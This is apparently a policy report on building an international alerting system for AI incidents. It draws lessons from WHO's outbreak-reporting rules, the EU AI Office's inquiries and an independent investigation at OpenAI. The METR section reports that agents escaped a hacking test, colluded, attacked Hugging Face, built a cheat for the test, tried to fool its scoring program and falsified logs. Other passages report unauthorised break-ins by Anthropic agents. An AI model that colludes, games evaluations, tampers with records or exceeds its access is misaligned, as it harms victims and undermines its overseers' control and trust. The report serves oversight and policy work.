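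WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government declines, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the government's views into account. Before 2024, the rule was that WHO "may" share the information after a refusal, and now it is that WHO "should". The change makes it harder for WHO to justify withholding the information but does not require WHO to share it. Governments also have no deadline for answering the offer, so a government could delay by not responding. In an AI reporting system, a fallback rule for when a government does not respond would close this gap.

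Article 11 requires WHO to send other states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a risk. But WHO generally can't share what a government has officially told it until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO declaring an international emergency, WHO confirming that the disease has spread across borders, or the country lacking the capacity to contain it. This restriction also covers reports from other states about imported cases, but not reports from doctors or journalists. Before sharing those, WHO must try to verify them and consult the government. This gives governments a reason to report outbreaks themselves, because their information gets more protection than it would if they waited for a newspaper to find out.

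The director-general can also declare an international emergency over a government's objection. If the two haven't agreed within 48 hours, the director-general consults a committee of experts and then decides.

### How often unofficial sources come first

Heymann and Rodier wrote in a 2001 article that informal sources had supplied about 65 percent of the world's first news of infectious disease events over the previous four years. Supporters of unofficial reporting often cite this figure, which is 25 years old and predates both SARS and the current regulations. Both men worked for WHO, which was then promoting its new system, but other WHO data from the same period give similar results. GPHIN alone was the first to pick up 56 percent of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001.

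Other studies have found both higher and lower shares:

| Study | Outbreaks | What the researchers counted | Unofficial source first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grein and colleagues (2000) | 246 | First report to reach WHO's verification team | 71% |
| Mondor and colleagues (2012) | 266 | First public report of outbreaks that WHO later published | 39% |
| *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (2015) | 111 | Earlier of the first official and first informal report | 70% |

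In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) note that they couldn't reproduce Grein and colleagues' figure of 65 percent. One likely reason is that they took their outbreaks from WHO's public announcements, which cover events that governments have usually confirmed, while Grein and colleagues used the confidential list, which also included unconfirmed reports. Mondor and colleagues also had trouble identifying the first source consistently. The safest conclusion is that unofficial sources have been first in between two fifths and seven tenths of the outbreaks that came to WHO's attention.

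The rumours WHO chose to follow up were rarely false, and it usually verified important events within 48 hours. Of the 246 outbreaks on the confidential list between July 1997 and July 1999, WHO later failed to substantiate two. It investigated another 69 reports without listing them. It couldn't substantiate four of those and reached no conclusion on seven, while most of the rest concerned events too small or too local to matter internationally. WHO's staff had already discarded most of the reports they received, so the low error rate reflects their judgement as much as the quality of the reports. An AI alerting body would need people able to make similar judgements about logs and malware.

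Unofficial reports seem to be somewhat faster, but the evidence is weaker than many supporters assume. In Mondor and colleagues' data, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its first public report was 23 days when an unofficial source reported first and 33 days when a government did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. But after they adjusted for region and period, the estimated gap shrank to about 5 percent, and the data were compatible with unofficial sources being slower.

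*Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (2015) compares official and informal reports of the same outbreaks, which is a better test. The official report came a median of 30 hours after the informal one, and in 61 percent of cases the two contained the same information. When the official report contained more, the median lag was almost seven days. Governments had apparently used some of that time to find out more, as supporters of home-state routing would expect. Waiting 30 hours for a fuller report may be acceptable for a disease that spreads over weeks, but it would be much harder to justify during a cyberattack.

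### How long detection takes

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) measured whether the world was getting faster at finding outbreaks. It used archived reports to estimate when outbreaks that WHO announced between 1996 and 2009 had started, been discovered and become public. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public knowledge, and both delays became shorter over the period.

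*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data by five years, to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, while the median time to public report stayed at 32. The number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from an average of 2.4 a year before 2007 to 0.75 a year afterwards.

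The new regulations may not be the main reason detection improved. After they took effect in June 2007, outbreaks were discovered at a rate 84 percent higher than before. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, they found the largest improvement at 2005, two years before the regulations applied. Countries may have prepared early for the rules, or the internet and the shock of SARS may have caused most of the improvement. The researchers found no significant change in public reporting after 2007. They point out that publication depends partly on a government's willingness to expose an outbreak, which better search software doesn't change.

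These studies include only outbreaks that WHO eventually announced. They therefore miss any outbreak that a government successfully hid, which limits their use in choosing a reporting route. Many start dates were also missing or estimated. Mondor and colleagues had to exclude 137 reports, 117 of which had no known start date.

### Wuhan

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about a cluster of viral pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO's system for scanning public sources also picked up a post about the cluster on ProMED, an email service for disease experts. China's national government hadn't notified WHO, but WHO could use its first source, the local commission's statement, because the regulations no longer made it wait for an official notice.

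| Step | SARS | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial signal | 27 November 2002 | 31 December 2019 |
| WHO asks China | 5 and 11 December 2002 | 1 January 2020 |
| China replies | 12 December 2002 | 3 January 2020 |
| WHO warns the public | 12 March 2003 | 5 January 2020 |

China's information arrived about two days after WHO asked for it, although Article 10 allows only 24 hours. WHO posted a short message on social media on 4 January and a fuller notice the next day, which reported 44 patients. Public notice came 5 days after the unofficial signal, compared with 105 days for SARS. The comparison is inexact because the SARS notice was a global alert, but the system clearly started much faster.

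WHO's information was still poor. In a notice on 5 January, it repeated the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding of no evidence of significant transmission between people. China publicly confirmed such transmission on 20 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. In the meantime, WHO could ask questions and offer help, but it had no power to examine patients or hospital records itself.

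Unofficial sources could fill some of this gap. *SARS to novel coronavirus*, an article from February 2020, reports that such sources helped to detect early cases outside Wuhan. But the reports soon became so numerous and so hard to check that ProMED was finding it increasingly difficult to take them all in. The sources also ran risks that the regulations did nothing to reduce. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, warned colleagues about the disease in a private chat on 30 December, and police reprimanded him on 3 January.

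The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed the early response. In May 2021 it recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without national governments' prior approval. It also recommended that WHO have the power to investigate such outbreaks in any country, with access at short notice.

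The power to publish would probably have made little difference in the first days of January 2020, because the cluster was already public knowledge. The power to investigate might have helped more, because WHO lacked reliable facts about how the disease spread. The 2024 amendments grant neither power, so WHO must still consult the government before sharing information and get its agreement before a visit.

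### American objections to the 2024 amendments

The United States formally rejected even these modest changes on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, in a *Joint Statement* by its health secretary and secretary of state (Kennedy and Rubio, 2025). They complained that the amendments could interfere with America's sovereign right to decide its own health policy, according to RTHK's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* (2025). They also objected to international policies that infringed on Americans' speech, privacy or personal liberties.

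The US health department's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the amended regulations would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The regulations' text doesn't support this. It defines WHO's temporary and standing recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirms that states have the sovereign right to make their own health laws.

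These statements contain no complaints about unofficial reports. The United States had accepted Article 9 for 18 years by then. In January 2022, under President Biden, it had proposed deleting the requirement that WHO consult a government before acting on such a report. Other states didn't accept the proposal, and the requirement remains. The American position on WHO's independence from governments has therefore depended heavily on who was president.

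President Trump began the American withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, before the dispute over the amendments reached its peak. The one-year notice period ended on 22 January 2026. His order complained about WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the size of American contributions and its inability to show independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of member states. The last complaint is almost the opposite of the sovereignty objection that WHO is too willing to bypass governments. An international body may also lose a powerful member because it seems too willing to believe another government.

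Neither decision shows that the United States will refuse to support a treaty because it includes a right to use unofficial reports. The rejection is better evidence of the risk of putting such a right in the same text as rules for responding to emergencies. Opponents objected to the response measures, but the rejection also covered the reporting rules. Negotiators could make an AI agreement harder to attack by limiting it to warnings. This might not be enough, because American officials described WHO's advice as a power to give orders even though the text expressly called it non-binding.

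### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI incidents have non-government sources like those WHO uses, such as Hugging Face in July and the newspaper that asked Google about Gemini's break-ins. Like WHO, an alerting body could ask a government about each such report and record whether it answered within 24 hours. Even if the body could not compel a reply, other states would learn which governments tended not to give one.

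The comparison is much weaker for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. An outbreak produces patients who visit doctors, talk to relatives and sometimes cross borders, so hundreds of people may see part of it. An agent that enters a database unnoticed may leave only a few lines in a log. Software that searched every newspaper would have found nothing about the Medicare case in the 83 days before OpenAI's email.

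WHO's informal sources also rarely caused the outbreak they report, whereas an AI developer may be both at fault and the only witness. Laboratory accidents are a closer parallel than natural outbreaks. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the real cause until 1992. The studies by Chan and Kluberg and their colleagues leave out laboratory accidents, so their figures are of little use for estimating how quickly the world would discover an AI developer's mistake.

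Confidentiality would also protect sources less in AI. Many doctors could have written an anonymous email about a hospital in Guangdong. If a report describes the internal reasoning of an unreleased model, the home government will know which company it came from, and the company may be able to work out which employee sent it. Both the company and the employee would need legal protection against punishment for reporting, which WHO's rules don't provide for its sources.

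WHO knows which government to ask about an outbreak because the outbreak is in a particular place. After an AI incident, the damage may be in Brazil, the computers in Singapore and the evidence in California. If asked to verify a report, the American government would have to ask the developer, because it has no equivalent of the public hospitals and laboratories that a health ministry can consult. The alerting body should therefore question the developer, the cloud provider and the home government at the same time. It would also need a way to check their answers.

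WHO must seek verification from the government before it acts on an unofficial report, and the government then has a day to reply. That delay is tolerable for outbreaks, which take a median of 20 days to discover, but it would be too long for a fast-moving attack. An AI alerting body would have to send basic protective advice while it was still seeking verification, and mark the advice as unconfirmed. It could wait for the government's reply before naming a company or publishing anything.

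Article 9 permits WHO to use reports from unofficial sources but doesn't require those sources to report anything. This works for disease because so many sources could report an outbreak that one of them usually will. An AI alerting body couldn't count on that when a single company holds all the evidence, so it would depend much more than WHO does on a legal duty to report.

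## How a company's claim can be checked

A legal duty to report would bring an alerting body more warnings, but some of them would be wrong. OpenAI, for example, had to correct what it first told Australia about credentials in the Medicare case. An alerting body needs a way to test such claims, and the EU's AI Office has tried harder to test them than any other foreign regulator.

### How a report can mislead

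The mistake about credentials looks honest. Companies that report early will make many such mistakes, and a home government would catch few of them on the first day, because its officials would be reading the same incomplete logs as the company. They would catch more over the following weeks, after questioning the engineers.

A company may also understate its own fault. It could blame a customer for something its AI agent did unprompted, or leave out that an employee had switched off a safeguard. A home government has the legal powers to find this out. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But a government that expects compensation claims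 from abroad has little reason to correct a company's flattering account before passing it on, even if it learns the truth.

Governments have a better motive to catch exaggeration, since a false alarm about a domestic company's product hurts exports. A developer might still overstate an incident to show how powerful its model is. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that industry warnings about AI wiping out humanity could be part of companies' marketing, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

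Finally, a company could accuse a rival, honestly or not. The US government can demand logs from both companies if they are American, but it can't demand them from an accused Chinese company, and some officials in Washington would be too ready to believe the accusation. An alerting body could treat such a report as a tip, warn other states about the method of attack, and name nobody until it had questioned the accused company.

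Catching any of this requires people who can read an agent's logs. The US government probably employs some, since it tests new models before their release, but it would need them at short notice and perhaps for weeks.

### The EU AI Office's inquiry

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI therefore notified the Commission within 11 days of identifying its own agents as the probable attackers of Hugging Face, and probably much sooner.

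At that point, the AI Office had to rely on companies' goodwill, because it couldn't enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. The Next Web reports that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

Later in August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models, asking about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because he represents AI companies that dealt with the Office and the 29th was a Saturday.

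Inside IT reports that by 12 October, Virkkunen had said in an interview that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews published a fuller account on 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The inquiry concerned the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the Office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient.

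On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the Office had received incident reports but still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

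As of early December 2026, the Office has announced no finding that either company broke the law, and neither company's answers to the November questions are public.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The companies could challenge the inquiry, because the incidents happened during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny reports that he also thought it a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

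A Commission official replied that the Office wouldn't enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions. That helps the Commission only if a court decides that a test meant to be sealed became a real-world test when the agent escaped.

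Scannell's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which lets developers experiment before they sell anything. But the unfinished agent that broke into Hugging Face put the company's European customers at no less risk than a finished one would have. If a court agreed with Scannell, the Office would lose its power to demand answers about the kind of incident that companies disclosed most often in 2026. An AI reporting law should therefore expressly cover training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends.

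### What the power to compel answers adds

A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be punished for refusing a request even if it has done nothing else wrong.

The Office may not have used this power fully. Mätzler reports that the Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The legal form of the requests about the incidents isn't public.

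If a company's written answers are inadequate, Article 92 of the act lets the Office check some claims by evaluating the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, governs how developers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. An evaluation could show that a model tends to attack outside systems when it can't solve a task, but only records can establish what the model did on a particular day in July.

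The EU case partly supports the idea that a recipient can check direct reports if it can compel answers. DN reports that all the companies replied to the August requests. The threat of a fine also makes a false reply riskier than a false press release. But the answers still come from the companies, which can't disclose a break-in they haven't found. The process is also slow. The questions of 6 November came 109 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. Compelled answers can correct a report over several months, but they come too late for duty officers who must decide the same night whether to forward it.

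An international alerting body doesn't control access to any market, so it would have to ask the EU's AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission or another regulator to put its questions to the company. That regulator needn't be in the company's home state, though the home government can still put pressure on it. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, according to The Next Web.

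### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR did the work without payment, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a post on the company blog of noze.

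About 1,200 agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a post about the report that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

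According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified, so a developer could hand over every log it has, in good faith, and still mislead the recipient. This kind of detail is hard to get from a company's own notice.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Greenblatt describes 7 to 13 July as "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope". The version of Wijk and colleagues' report on Redwood's website lists a longer period, starting on 26 June, but the investigators concentrated on the week in July. They therefore spent little time on earlier incidents in training or on the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces the report's opening, mentions both.

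OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the redactions but not about the investigation's scope, because the investigators couldn't judge the importance of records they never looked for.

According to The Decoder, METR wants deeper investigations that establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to trace the misbehaviour to its cause, such as a training run that rewarded it, and check whether the developer's fix addresses that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

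Under a compulsory system, a company gives up control over what investigators see. In US air accident investigations, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can issue subpoenas. The aircraft's manufacturer contributes engineers, but it can't tell the board which week of the maintenance records to read. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders, since no law required it to. A less open company could have refused or picked an uninteresting week for them to examine.

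The September White House accord might provide more outside scrutiny. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. However, the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI argues that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. It recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU's reporting rules don't require them, so OpenAI could meet its duty to notify the AI Office without letting anyone else examine the evidence.

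It also recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an action on somebody else's computer to the agent and company behind it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to Hardwareluxx, but a victim can know exactly what an intruder did without knowing whose agent it was. Developers could give each test agent its own credential and register the network addresses their tests use. These measures would help expose a false accusation against a rival. They would work less well for an agent that had moved to stolen accounts on other machines, so investigators would still need the developer's records.

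GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs, which it could do only because it still had the records. Storing every agent's reasoning and tool calls is expensive, and a company that expects a lawsuit may prefer a short retention period. A rule could require companies to keep records of all test runs for a minimum period and forbid deletion once they suspect an incident.

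A company could send the alerting body a cryptographic hash of its logs and later use it to prove that it hadn't altered them since. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone changes a single character of the file. The company can send one within minutes without revealing what the logs contain. But a hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed, so it wouldn't show whether an agent had already falsified the logs.

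Another recommendation would require developers to plan how to fix the failures an investigation finds. Somebody would check that they had done so, and the lessons would then go to the rest of the industry.

### Cloud providers as second witnesses

A cloud provider can test parts of a developer's account against records that the developer didn't write. Suppose a developer reports that a runaway agent attacked a Brazilian hospital from rented machines between 2 and 5 am, and that it shut the agent down at 5.10. The provider can check:

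- which account rented the machines, and which credentials started them
- how much computing power they used, and whether that use stopped at 5.10
- which outside addresses they contacted, when, and how much data they exchanged.

If the machines sent the hospital 40 gigabytes and were still running at 6, the developer has understated the incident. If they never contacted the hospital, the developer may have blamed the wrong agent. But the provider usually can't read encrypted traffic, and its records are of little help in determining fault.

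Not every developer uses an outside cloud provider whose records could be used to check its claim. Google trains its models on its own computers, so if its agent escaped, the cloud records would be Google's own. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these providers lose money if a report damages the developer. They may still report a problem, as Amazon did when it told US officials about the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5. But an alerting body should prefer raw records to a provider's assurance that nothing is wrong.

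A provider's contracts usually forbid it to disclose a customer's data, and European privacy law may protect personal details in the logs. The US Stored Communications Act protects the contents of files more strictly than account and traffic records. A provider can generally give those records to a private recipient, but to give them to American authorities it needs legal process, the customer's consent or an exception such as an emergency.

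The developer's consent would solve most of this problem when it reports an incident itself. Once the developer had filed a notice, its cloud contract could let the provider answer a few narrow questions from the alerting body, such as whether the developer's machines had contacted a given address. The developer wouldn't have to expose its other work.

Checking a claim is harder when the provider suspects a customer who has reported nothing. A criminal running a stolen model won't consent to disclosure, and asking would tip him off. The provider could send a notice that describes the attack without identifying the customer, and a court could decide whether to order the release of the name.

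### How much a second report adds

An invented example shows why the source of a second report matters. Of 1,000 suspected emergencies, 50 are real. Companies report 80 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the false ones, so the alerting body receives 40 true reports and 95 false ones. Any one report therefore has about a 30 percent chance (40 / 135) of being true.

The body then asks the cloud provider whether its traffic records support the report. Suppose they do in 70 percent of real cases and 5 percent of false ones, so that a confirmation is 14 times as likely if the event is real. The provider would then confirm, on average, 28 of the 40 true reports and 4.75 of the 95 false ones. A confirmed report would have a 28 / 32.75, or about 85 percent, chance of being true.

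If the provider only repeats what the developer told it, it will confirm true and false reports about equally often. The probability that the report is true stays at about 30 percent, even though two companies now appear to agree.

If officials in the home government forward a notice after reading only the company's account, their endorsement adds almost nothing to the evidence that the event is real. If they have examined the machines or have their own intelligence, it could add as much as the provider's traffic records. A government that forwards a warning should therefore say what its endorsement is based on.

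If the provider checks its records and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 12 percent. That is still more than double the original 5 percent, because the agent may have used machines elsewhere.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | After one report | After independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 85% |
| Only 1% of suspected emergencies are real | 7% | 53% |
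| Companies report 30% of false cases | 12% | 66% |
| Companies report 1% of false cases | 81% | 98% |

Penalising false reports could make the remaining reports more credible, but it could also deter honest companies from reporting. If a penalty halved both true and false reports, each report would be no more credible than before, and the alerting body would hear of 20 of the 50 real emergencies instead of 40. The law should therefore punish companies that lie, but not those that report early in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

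### When to log, query or warn

An alerting body doesn't have to be sure that an emergency is real before it responds. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, B the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the response would cause if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C). A response that would do little harm in a false alarm therefore needs much less evidence than one that would do a lot.

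| Response | What staff do | Invented ratio of B to C | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the report and when it arrived | – | None |
| Query | Question the developer, cloud provider, home government and apparent victim | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Warn in confidence | Send protective advice to technicians in threatened states, marked as unconfirmed | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Warn publicly | Publish the danger and what people should do | 2 to 3 | 60% |

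With these figures, a rumour with a 5 percent chance of being true justifies questions but no warning. A single company report, with a 30 percent chance of being true, justifies an immediate confidential warning, and independent confirmation justifies a public one. If the provider found nothing, the chance would fall to 12 percent, just enough to keep the confidential warning in place, and staff would tell its recipients about the doubt.

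The thresholds should depend on how much harm is at stake. If the possible harm were ten times greater, a confidential warning would be worth sending at a probability of about 1 percent. A public warning that taught attackers a new method would do more harm and need stronger evidence. Publishing the name of the company responsible is a separate decision, because a hospital can disconnect its systems without knowing whose agent is attacking them.

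Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) describes a similar sequence after an attack on the Commission in October. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October. It also took several applications offline as a precaution. On 5 November, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned about ARTEX, a freely available hacking tool that uses AI, and said it had seen similar activity against EU bodies. Politico reports that CERT-EU had detected the attackers using ARTEX.

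The Commission kept quiet about the attack for four weeks and confirmed it publicly only on 19 November, the day Politico revealed it. Defenders had received a warning about the tool two weeks earlier, so the silence probably did them little harm. But at the time, the Commission's AI Office was pressing two companies for fuller accounts of their own incidents.
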